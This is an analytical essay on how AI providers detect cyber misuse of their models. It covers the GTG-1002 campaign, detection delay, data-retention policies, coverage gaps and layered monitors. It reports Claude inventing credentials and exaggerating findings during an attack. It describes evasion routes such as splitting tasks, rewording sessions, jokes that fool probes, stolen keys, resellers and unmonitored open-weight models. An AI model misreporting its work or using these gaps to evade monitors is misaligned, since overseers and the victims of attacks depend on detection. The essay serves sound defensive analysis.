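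The lack of independent confirmation is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about detection from this case. Bell listed what would normally support such a claim: indicators outsiders can analyse, victims' statements, a government's agreement on who was responsible, checks by other researchers, and more detail on how the provider detected the attack. None of these came with the disclosure. He also noted that confirmation often takes time and that its absence on the first day did not refute Anthropic's account.

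The two-week delay is Anthropic's own figure, and outsiders would need the victims' records to check when the intrusions began. The House Committee on Homeland Security called the operation "partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), but it was relying on Anthropic's report. The think tank IAPS also based its analysis on that report, and notes in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that the operation's actual impact is unknown.

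Other critics doubted that Claude had done so much of the work. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, said he refused to believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Ars Technica also questioned how useful the automation was when so few intrusions succeeded. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

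Klein conceded some of this. He described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and said that building the software framework, the hardest part, had taken a lot of human work. Claude also invented credentials and exaggerated its findings, so the operators had to check its output. He still estimated that the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. The operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 make a high degree of autonomy more plausible, although most of the evidence for them comes from Anthropic.

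The exact percentage, though disputed, is not very important for detection, because an automated alarm went off whether Claude did 60% of the work or 90%. A provider has more time when humans do a larger share, since an attack moves more slowly if people have to check each result.

GTG-1002 is reasonable evidence that a provider's records can contain enough to reconstruct a campaign spread over many accounts. It doesn't show how often a provider would manage this, because nobody knows how many similar campaigns went unnoticed. It also doesn't show that software could do the job alone, since people led the investigation. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have built something in private, and suggested that the hackers wanted publicity. If so, they were easier to catch than a group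 that valued secrecy. This is speculation, and the group's efforts to hide its traffic count against it.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to its detection, so it too depends on which event "detection" refers to:

delay to flagging = time of the first flag − time of the first offensive act

delay to stopping = time the attacker loses access − time of the first offensive act

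Anthropic flagged GTG-1002 at most about two weeks after the first activity it could confirm. The last ban could have come as late as 24 days after that activity, although Anthropic cut off some accounts sooner.

An invented example shows why the two delays need separate figures. An attacker has a list of thirty targets and tries three a day, starting on day 1. A monitor correctly flags the activity at the end of day 2, when 24 targets remain. The provider then investigates for ten days and bans the attacker at the end of day 12. The attacker finished the list on day 10, so the ban protected none of the 24.

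| End of the day on which the provider cuts off the attacker | Targets tried | Targets spared |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Day 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Day 8 | 24 | 6 |
| Day 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Day 12 | 30 | 0 |

If an attacker has N targets and tries r of them a day, a provider that bans the attacker after T days spares N − rT targets, or none if rT is larger than N. An attacker with 30 targets who tries three a day finishes in ten days. Shortening the response from twelve days to ten therefore spares none of them, but shortening it to eight spares six. If one attempt in six succeeds, a ban at the end of day 2 leaves an average of one victim, compared with five for a ban at the end of day 12.

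A provider could still report a good average delay while missing many campaigns, because the average leaves out any campaign it never finds. Recall within a time limit is more informative. This is the share of all campaigns that the provider stops within, say, a day of their start. If a provider faces twenty campaigns, stops three within an hour and eleven more within two weeks, and never finds the other six, its recall is 15% within an hour and 70% within two weeks, and only the second figure could be called a large majority.

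### How fast the attacks move

GTG-1002 could have completed a theft within a working day. In one example from Anthropic, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write an exploit, break in and look around the internal network. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another example, Claude took two to six hours to log in to a database with stolen credentials, copy its contents and sort them by their value to an intelligence service. The operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. Together, the two examples took three to ten hours of work by Claude and at most half an hour by the operator, excluding time spent moving between machines and waiting for the operator.

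Attackers in 2026 were at least as quick. Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. It also reports breaches that took two to three hours in total. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days by repeating one successful method with small changes. That is seven or eight targets a day, more than twice the pace in the invented example. If a provider had flagged this attacker at the end of day 2 and investigated for ten days, it would have banned them eight days after their last attack. Typical attackers may well be slower, since Anthropic picked notable cases.

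A provider that wants to protect the first victim of such an attack probably has an hour or two, and sometimes less. It would have to act during the session in which the model tests the flaw or tries the stolen password. Acting within a day would be too late for that victim but could still protect most of the others. If an attacker spread thirty targets evenly over four days, a ban after 24 hours would spare about 22 of them, and a ban after four days would spare none.

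Slower campaigns leave more time for detection. After stealing one company's AI keys, ShinyHunters affiliates used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Detection in the first week could have prevented some of these attacks. A single deadline for every attack would be rather arbitrary, although a one-day limit would separate systems that can interrupt a fast campaign from those that mostly document it afterwards.

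GTG-1002 needed approvals from its operators, which also gave Anthropic some time. According to Klein, the group mostly kept office hours and took weekends off, so a finished exploit may sometimes have waited until morning for someone to approve it. A provider can't count on such pauses, because some attackers don't wait for approval. GTG-50020, for example, ran agents that looked for flaws in live web applications and exploited them without human supervision.

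Some attackers can be found before they attack anyone. GTG-10007, the Chinese espionage group, had AI agents search network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of these automated efforts produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A provider that recognised the purpose of this work could have acted before the group used the flaws. Anthropic says it often acts similarly early against influence operations, the covert campaigns that spread deceptive political content, because it may see the operators planning and writing before they publish. Hacking is harder to judge at this stage because legitimate researchers search the same kinds of products for flaws. Evidence of an attack is usually weaker the earlier a provider looks, which raises the risk of cutting off someone who has done nothing wrong.

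### Whether a late detection should count

In its roadmap, Anthropic promises "effective investigations" and doesn't mention preventing harm, so a system that reconstructed an attack after the theft could meet the published goal. There are good reasons to count such late detection. The victim may not know about the break-in, and a warning lets it remove back doors and change stolen passwords before the attackers return. Banning the attackers' accounts can protect their next targets. Anthropic also used what it learned from GTG-1002 to improve its cyber classifiers, and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. If late detection didn't count, a provider would have less reason to search its old records and would never warn some victims.

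The objection is that a long enough time limit makes the goal almost meaningless. A provider could search its records once every three months, find every campaign that had already finished, and report 100% recall, but this would not recover any of the stolen data. Speed is also a large part of the expected benefit of automation, since human analysts can already investigate attacks that ended weeks ago. Someone who hears that a company detects a large majority of sophisticated attacks will probably assume that it stops many of them.

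A late detection should count towards the share of attacks that a provider finds, because the promise in the roadmap is to find and explain attacks, but not towards the share that it stops in time. The provider would need to publish both figures and set the time limit before it began counting, or it could choose whichever limit made its results look best. For campaigns with many victims, it should also estimate how many targets its action spared, since an attacker with 30 targets could be stopped after two or after 29. GTG-1002 would count as found under these rules, but Anthropic would have to give the dates of the intrusions and the bans before anyone could judge how much of the campaign it stopped.

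## Which uses of a model its provider can see

A provider can investigate only activity it has a record of. If most attacks ran where the provider keeps no records, even an excellent automated investigator would miss them, and the provider could not tell this from the investigator's results.

Most ordinary use of Claude leaves a record. According to The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out to keep their chats out*, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if consumers let it train on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for businesses that use the API, with exceptions for enforcing its usage policy and complying with the law.

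A month of records is enough to reconstruct many campaigns, including GTG-1002's. But if an attacker surveys a network and waits five weeks before breaking in, the record of the survey may be gone by then, unless a monitor has already flagged it.

### Customers with zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider discards each request and its answer once the model has finished. OpenAI offers this to API customers it has approved in advance.

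The provider's live classifiers still work, and because it bills the customer, it knows who is paying and how much they use. It could notice that a customer's traffic had tripled overnight, or that a classifier had blocked 200 of the customer's requests in an hour. OpenAI also still logs administrative events, such as changes to a customer's users and API keys.

A provider that discards requests can't go back and read them together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A classifier might reasonably pass both requests, and the provider has discarded the first by the time the second arrives.

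Stolen API keys make this gap more serious. Zero data retention applies to the customer's account or workspace, so a thief who uses the customer's key gets the same protection from scrutiny. The danger is realistic. The hacktivist GTG-50029 used other customers' keys for a month, although Anthropic did find that attacker.

### How Anthropic changed its terms in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic set a roadmap goal of deciding which customers should get zero data retention and how to keep such use safe as models improve. It was concerned that offering zero data retention to everyone would harm detection and limit what the company learns from real-world use. It promised to complete an internal report by April 1 and, within six weeks of finishing it, to publish a new goal or announce that it would not set one.

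Anthropic finished the report on March 29 but has not published it. On May 5 it decided not to set a new goal with a deadline. It said it had begun "a major project" to improve data retention for certain future models, and that other internal processes would put enough pressure on the company to finish.

The new rule came five weeks later, on June 9, with the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Under the rule, Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as espionage, data extortion and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt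 in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Customers disliked the rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that it overrode companies' existing zero-retention agreements and that they could not opt out. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the terms. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. Anthropic nevertheless called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

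Anthropic has since softened the rule. Its *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to the rule, still gives 30 days as the minimum and includes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both added on November 9. But eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. So as of late November, some use of even Anthropic's most capable models left no stored text.

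The temporary exception is a bridge to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers hold the records themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed it with more than 100 customers, including large banks. The early version began rolling out on November 23. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes how it works:

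1. The customer stores 30 days of prompts and answers with its own cloud company and holds the encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks.
3. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversations and decides how to respond.
4. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the data.

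The system restores much of what zero data retention removes, because software can again compare a customer's sessions over a month. The interval between scans will matter, since some of the attackers described earlier finished a break-in within two to three hours. Customers also have a good reason to act on alerts about stolen keys. The system works less well if the customer is the attacker, perhaps through a front company, because the detailed alert then goes to the attacker and Anthropic has only its own, less detailed one.

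Linking records from different customers is harder. If an attacker uses keys stolen from five companies, each company's store holds only part of the evidence. In its announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts", but doesn't explain whether the software can combine findings from different customers' stores.

The 30-day rule also leaves out the models that attackers are known to have used. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, every case in Anthropic's September threat report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one case of copying a model. The rule doesn't cover these models, so eligible customers can still use them with zero data retention. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic chose not to impose a similar requirement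 on the latest Opus. This may matter little in practice, since many attackers presumably use ordinary accounts, which Anthropic records.

### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI has continued to offer zero data retention for its most capable models. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), it acknowledged that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction alone, while some serious risks appear only across several. It announced Private Safety Processing to address this. Automated systems read related interactions that are stored either by the customer or by OpenAI, encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide on enforcement. It sees the content only if the customer chooses to share it.

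This is close to Anthropic's newer system, and the two companies now differ less than they did in June. The main difference is that Anthropic by default requires 30 days of records for its most capable models, with a temporary exception for some customers, while OpenAI lets approved customers choose to have none of their text stored.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He also points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. A provider that holds only alerts can count them and compare their timing, but it can't check whether an alert was right or read requests that didn't trigger one.

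OpenAI is also testing private inference, which, according to Metz, would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. What the provider could see would then depend on the software running inside the sealed system and what that software could report.

### Privacy and safety

Customers who want short retention are often protecting other people's secrets. A law firm cannot waive its clients' confidentiality to help an AI company find hackers, and a bank may have to notify its customers before another company can store their data. Almost all the stored text would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. In the earlier invented example, harmless accounts were 99.9% of the total. The store would also attract thieves and spies, since it would hold a month of the most sensitive work of many large companies. A promise not to misuse the data doesn't protect it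 from theft, and a provider can change its promises, as Anthropic did in June for customers who had negotiated zero retention.

Long retention lets a provider go back to earlier evidence, including the harmless-looking pieces of an attack that was split up. A warning from a victim or another AI company may arrive weeks after the first request, and without records the provider can't work out who else the attacker targeted. Retention also helps customers whose keys were stolen. Stored context can also clear innocent people, since a request to test a stolen password looks bad alone but may look ordinary after a week of authorised security work.

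Both arguments are strong, and storage under the customer's control addresses much of each. It seems reasonable for a bank whose own security staff can read the alerts. But it is a poor substitute for records in one place when a campaign is spread over many customers, and counting such customers as fully covered would be a mistake.

### Cloud platforms and resellers

Many customers use a model through a cloud company rather than its developer. The cloud company bills them and may hold the only copy of the text. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, an answer on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft employee Singh (2025) said that Microsoft kept prompts to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but that OpenAI could not access them. Customers approved for lighter monitoring could avoid this storage. Under these terms, Microsoft could investigate an attack on its own platform,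 but OpenAI could not connect that attack with activity elsewhere.

Anthropic's 30-day rule also applies on cloud platforms. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models, AWS made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable to customers who had not agreed to let it store data and share it with the developer. Anthropic says the retained data stays in Amazon's cloud for Bedrock customers and in Google's cloud for customers of Google's platform. An investigator working across platforms would therefore need access to separate data stores. Customers' existing terms still apply to Claude models the rule doesn't cover.

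When users reach a model through a reseller, the developer may not be able to tell them apart. If the reseller sends all its users' requests through one account, the developer may see the text but not which user wrote it. The reseller can usually identify the user, but it may have no monitors for cyberattacks. Data retention requirements can also differ between models offered by the same reseller. When GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant, it told users that the model required data retention, unlike the other Claude models there.

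Some resellers also hide what they are doing. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. The Next Web reports that almost 300,000 requests passed through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. Each account averaged about 55 requests, or five or six a day, which would look like light personal use. One user's session could be scattered over many accounts, and each account could mix the work of many users. If one of Moonshot's customers was planning an attack, Anthropic might have had the whole plan in its records but no practical way to piece it together.

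### Several providers and open-weight models

An attacker can also divide the work between providers. In Houze's example, the first question could go to ChatGPT and the second to Claude. Even if both providers stored everything, each would have the account, payment details and text for only its own half of the plan.

Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so an attacker who uses one needs no provider. If the model runs on the attacker's own machine, nobody else has billing data, request counts or classifier results. The attacker can also remove any safeguards. Signs of the attack remain only outside the model, in the victim's network logs or in files the attacker leaves behind.

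A provider may still see the preparation for an attack that runs on other models. The Next Web describes a surveillance platform in Mali whose builder used Claude for the engineering but ran the finished system on local models. Anthropic could ban the account, but the platform kept working. Someone could build an attack tool the same way, and the provider's records would cover how the tool was built but not how it was used.

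In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, warned Congress of another way attackers could gain access to capable models that no provider monitors. A rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, which passes on the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. If the rival then releases its model openly, attackers can use those abilities without a provider seeing what they do. Stricter monitoring could push more attackers toward such models, though these would usually be weaker than the monitored ones.

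### What sharing between providers can restore

Providers can piece together part of a campaign that is split across their services by sharing what they find. According to Meserole, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. Many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government.

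Suppose Anthropic bans an attacker and sends the other members the attacker's network addresses and a fingerprint of the malware. OpenAI can search its own records for them, find the matching account and perhaps discover victims that Anthropic never saw. The companies can do this without exchanging customers' conversations. The three members that run large cloud platforms could also look for signs of the attack on machines that the attacker rents from them.

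Sharing has limits. OpenAI can match a fingerprint only against text it still has, so a tip that arrives after 40 days may be too late. Someone also has to notice the campaign first, and neither company has a reason to send a warning if its half looks harmless. Moonshot and other Chinese developers are not members. No agreement can recover records of a model running on an attacker's laptop. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also advised them to send a few useful signals rather than large amounts of data, which matters more if the recipients search automatically.

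### The arithmetic of coverage

The effect of these gaps on recall is simple to calculate:

overall recall = share of attacks on recorded surfaces × recall on those surfaces

If 60% of attacks pass through recorded surfaces and the system catches 90% of those, it catches 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of all attacks. Even a perfect investigator would catch only 60%. Catching 95% of the recorded attacks instead of 90% would add three percentage points to the total, while recording 70% of attacks instead of 60% would add nine. To catch 80% of all attacks while still catching 90% of those it records, a provider would need to record about 89% of them.

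Live classifiers can add something on unrecorded surfaces. The table follows 100 invented attacks and assumes that classifiers alone catch one in five.

| Where the attack runs | Attacks | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded surfaces | 60 | 54 |
| Unrecorded surfaces with live classifiers | 25 | 5 |
| Other providers' models and open-weight models | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 59 |

Attackers can change these proportions. If 20 of the 60 on recorded surfaces switched to open-weight models, the system would catch 36 of the remaining 40, and the total caught would fall from 59 to 41. Its recall on recorded surfaces would still be 90%, so a provider that published only that figure would report no decline.

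Anthropic's goal starts with "a subset of product surfaces", which reduces coverage further. Suppose half of all attacks that use Claude occur on those surfaces, and 30% of all AI-enabled attacks use Claude. A system with 90% recall on those surfaces would catch 45% of the attacks that use Claude and about 14% of all AI-enabled attacks. The 45% is the fairer measure of Anthropic's performance, because the 14% also reflects attacks that never used its models. Neither figure is a large majority, despite the system's high recall on the surfaces it covers.

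A result that covers only some surfaces could therefore show that automated investigation works, but would be little evidence about attacks elsewhere. Anthropic could make the result more informative by naming the surfaces and publishing the share of its traffic they carry. Anthropic would also have to state which customers' records the system could read, since Claude Code may leave a full record for one customer and none for another. The share of traffic would still be only a rough guide to the share of attacks, because attackers who want to stay hidden have a reason to choose surfaces the system doesn't cover.

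## How monitors find suspect activity across sessions and accounts

A provider that keeps records has far more than people could read, so software has to pick out the few that deserve a closer look. It can do this in layers. The first layers use little enough computation to run on every exchange, but their results are based on little evidence. Later layers compare sessions and accounts, which takes more stored data and often more computation.

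| Layer | Input | Output | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One request, its answer or both | A score, sometimes a block | A model call on every exchange | Blocks honest security work, passes steps that look harmless |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | A score | Very low | Misreads unusual wording or tone |
| Session monitor | The conversation so far | A score that changes during the session | Rises steeply with the session's length | Flags preparation before any harm |
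| Summaries | Many sessions | Short descriptions, then descriptions of those | One model call per session and a few more | Drops the detail that connects two sessions |
| Clustering | Descriptions or transcripts from many users | Groups of similar use | Low for most traffic | Groups people by topic instead of by attacker |
| Account linking | Payment, network, timing, tools and text | Groups of accounts that may share an owner | Mostly database searches | Splits one attacker or merges strangers |

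### Classifiers on single exchanges

A provider can block any exchange that a classifier scores above a set threshold. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5, it published a list of the cyber uses that the model's classifiers should and should not stop. The list has four categories:

- Prohibited use includes ransomware, malware development, hiding from security tools and moving stolen data out of a victim's network. The classifiers should block all of it.
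- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, writing exploits and moving between machines in a network. Security professionals do these things every day, but Anthropic expects to block them until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models could also find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
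- Benign use includes debugging, patching, analysing logs and taking malware apart to study it. Any block here is probably a mistake.

These classifiers do not cover game cheating, web scraping, theft from crypto wallets, or fraud and scams that don't use malware, although separate classifiers block some of these. An attacker who begins by tricking an employee into revealing a password might therefore not trigger the cyber classifiers until a later step.

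Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests by setting what it calls a "safety margin", which lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe. A wider margin raises both recall and the false positive rate, and Anthropic made Fable 5's margin wider than those of earlier models. Jailbreaks can also make classifiers fail. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find.

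OpenAI leaves more room for responses other than blocking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says the company was planning as though each new model could reach its "high" level in cyber. A model at that level can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI monitors all products that use its frontier models. If activity looks unsafe, the company may block the answer, send the request to a less capable model, or escalate the case to a mix of automated and human review. The review considers severity and repeat behaviour, so it already covers more than a single exchange.

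Both companies describe the purpose of their safeguards, but neither gives recall or false positive rates, so it is hard to judge how accurate the safeguards are. Some indirect evidence suggests that Fable's classifiers have an effect. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities to train its own model. According to Anthropic, the safeguards degraded the attempt and Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

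Besides classifiers, Anthropic uses access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which examines exchanges after the model has answered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists a similar set of safeguards for chemical and biological misuse.

### Probes

A probe does a similar job to a classifier but reads the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes text. Developers train the probe on activations from examples that they have labelled as harmful or harmless. In the simplest kind of probe, the score is a weighted sum:

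score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b.

A probe adds only the small calculation described above, because the model already computes its activations to answer the user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns probes for cyber misuse of Google's Gemini models, points out that monitoring every interaction with a second, comparably capable model could double the cost. Like a live classifier, a probe also works under zero data retention.

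A provider can combine probes with a larger model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested a cascade in which a probe checks every exchange and passes the cases it is most uncertain about to a model that uses more compute. The cascade did better than either part alone across a range of compute budgets. Suppose the probe uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the larger model uses 100, and the probe passes 2% of exchanges to the larger model. The cascade then uses an average of 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per exchange, compared with 100 for sending every exchange to the larger model.

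If the cascade's probe is confident but wrong, the larger model never receives the exchange and can't correct the error. The same study found that humour could lower a probe's score for serious content, and that a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering" could make the probe fail. A provider could reduce the problem by also sending the larger model a small random sample of exchanges the probe labelled safe.

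### Why one exchange is not enough

No amount of training lets a classifier or a probe connect the steps of a divided task, which may each look ordinary.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this problem. The study used dangerous questions in biology and cybersecurity that well-guarded models refuse and weak models cannot answer. It tested whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by Meta, could distinguish pieces of these questions from pieces of similar questions that guarded models answer freely.

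The measure was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on the divided questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks, rising to 0.76 and 0.89 after training on examples of each kind. The training examples came from the same source as the test, which made the test easier, but the detector still often could not tell a piece of a harmful task from a piece of a harmless one.

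A monitor therefore needs memory. It could remember the current conversation, one user's earlier sessions, or the activity of many users.

### Following a whole session

A session monitor scores the conversation as it develops. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, used about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents to test how much this helps. Some transcripts contained a harmful task the user had divided into steps, and others were harmless controls. In some of the harmful transcripts, unrelated requests separated the steps. The baseline monitor received only the agent's latest message, while the others received everything up to that point.

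With a false positive rate of at most 10%, the baseline caught 78% of the divided tasks and a monitor given the whole conversation caught 96%. A 10% false positive rate would be far too high for a provider that wanted to ban every account the monitor flagged.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when the first flag came. They defined a window for each harmful task, from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it completed the goal. In one example, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, at message 25 commits to sending it, and at message 68 mails the stolen passwords to the attacker. A first flag at message 1 is too early because nothing harmful has happened yet, one at message 25 is timely, and one at message 71 is too late.

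The monitor with the best recall did poorly on this measure. Its first flag fell inside the window in only 17% of harmful transcripts, compared with 33% for the baseline. When the researchers told a monitor with the same context to judge the agent's latest action instead of the whole set of tasks, recall was almost the same, at 94%, and the share of timely flags rose to 43%. The best monitor on this measure, which first picked out relevant quotations and then judged them, reached 50%. These shares are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold for each monitor on the test data.

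Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Early flags are a serious problem for a provider that blocks at the first flag, because it would interrupt people who were only doing preparatory work. They matter less to investigators, who can treat an early flag as a reason to keep watching.

On most of the models tested, the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28–48% of the transcripts in which it refused as soon as the task became harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives, but the flags are still useful to a provider looking for attackers, since a refused request can reveal what the user wanted.

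Judging actions also works better for detecting prompt injections, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it. The account may belong to a customer whose own requests are harmless. On these attacks, the monitor that judged the tasks' overall intent scored an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than chance, while the one that judged the agent's actions scored 0.985.

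One model wrote all the transcripts and simulated the agents' tools, and it did not adapt the transcripts to the monitors. The comparison between monitors is therefore more reliable than the absolute recall figures, and recall would probably be lower against real attackers.

Session monitoring can also require a lot of computation. If a monitor rereads the whole conversation after each of n equally long messages, it reads n(n + 1)/2 messages in total. For a session of 100 messages, that is 5,050, compared with 100 if it read each message once. Providers can reduce the computation by storing and reusing earlier results, or by checking less often.

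### Remembering one user's sessions

Giving a monitor everything a user has ever asked creates problems when the history is long. Brown and colleagues first tried a monitor that kept only a user's most recent prompts. It failed when a user's history was mostly harmless, because newer prompts pushed out the suspicious ones. They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from histories of 10 to 400 prompts, and asked a model whether the collection as a whole suggested misuse.

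With this memory, the AUC of a large general model, Llama 3 70B, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The AUC of the trained version of Llama Guard, a much smaller model, rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was presumably better at identifying what the prompts had in common. Many harmless prompts could still raise the false positive rate considerably. The experiment assumed that the provider could trace all of a user's prompts to that user.

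Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested a similar memory on attacks spread over many sessions. The test had 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, half of which resembled attacks. Three monitors used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first, the baseline, judged each session alone. The second read the full log of all sessions at once, and the third read a memory of the 50 entries that a program ranked as most telling.

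Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect by having another model reword the sessions that the baseline had flagged, while keeping details such as file names and web addresses. Each monitor then ran on both versions.

| Monitor | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms on difficult harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
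| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Memory of 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The monitor did worse with the full log than with the small memory, although every log fitted well within the amount of text the model can read at once. In six of the reworded attacks, the baseline flagged at least one session but the monitor with the full log judged the whole history to be routine, apparently because the few suspicious sessions were less noticeable among all the others. The full log did help with attacks in which no session looked suspicious alone, and the monitor caught five of those twelve.

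More context raised recall in the single conversations that Pramod and colleagues studied, but it could hide an attack in the longer histories that Azarafrooz studied. Choosing which context to keep may therefore matter more than keeping all of it.

The three monitors together caught 21 of the 26 reworded attacks. A provider that acted whenever any one of them raised an alarm would also have acted on false alarms in at least nine of the 14 difficult harmless cases.

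This is a small test, and its author works for Intrinsec AI, a company with an interest in the subject. It used one family of models and instructions that nobody had tried to improve. The rewording was designed to get past the baseline, which gave the memory an advantage. An attacker who targeted the memory could probably make it perform worse.

*Magnet* (2026) instead records the capabilities a user has accumulated across sessions. In one session, a user might build a page that imitates a company's login screen, and weeks later, a way to store the passwords people type into it. The record could show that the user had nearly assembled a phishing attack. According to the paper, this record would itself be dangerous in the wrong hands.

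### Summaries and clusters

Hierarchical summarisation is a cheaper way to cover long histories. A model first writes a short summary of each session, then summarises groups of these summaries. It can repeat this until the result is short enough for a person or another model to read.

Suppose an account has 200 sessions of 20,000 words each, or four million words. Summaries of 100 words reduce this to 20,000 words, and summarising them in groups of 20 leaves ten short descriptions of what the account does. A monitor can detect from these that someone who claims to be testing one company's defences has worked on 15 companies, even if no single session looked suspicious.

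This method takes about one model call per session, and most of the compute goes to the first reading. The main risk is that the first summary leaves out something that later proves important. For example, "tested a server for a known flaw" describes a session fairly but omits the server's name, which might be the only connection to another account. The summaries should therefore keep exact names and addresses, or at least point back to the original text while the provider still has it.

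Clustering software groups similar conversations from different users, and a model then describes each group. Anthropic introduced an early system of this kind, Clio, in 2024 to learn how people used Claude without having analysts read their conversations. Analysts saw descriptions of the groups, and Clio withheld groups so small that one person's use might stand out.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such descriptions, includes a prompt for writing them. The model must write two sentences and a name of at most ten words, and must "assume neither good nor bad faith". The name has to be specific, such as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites", because a vague label like "write content" would be useless for monitoring.

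A minimum group size protects privacy but makes small campaigns harder to find. If analysts see only groups of, say, 50 accounts or more, one attacker's three accounts will either be left out or merge into a larger group. The minimum suits research on how people use a model, and analysts can still find large spam networks. To find quiet intrusions, they need a way to examine small groups, with strict limits on who can see them.

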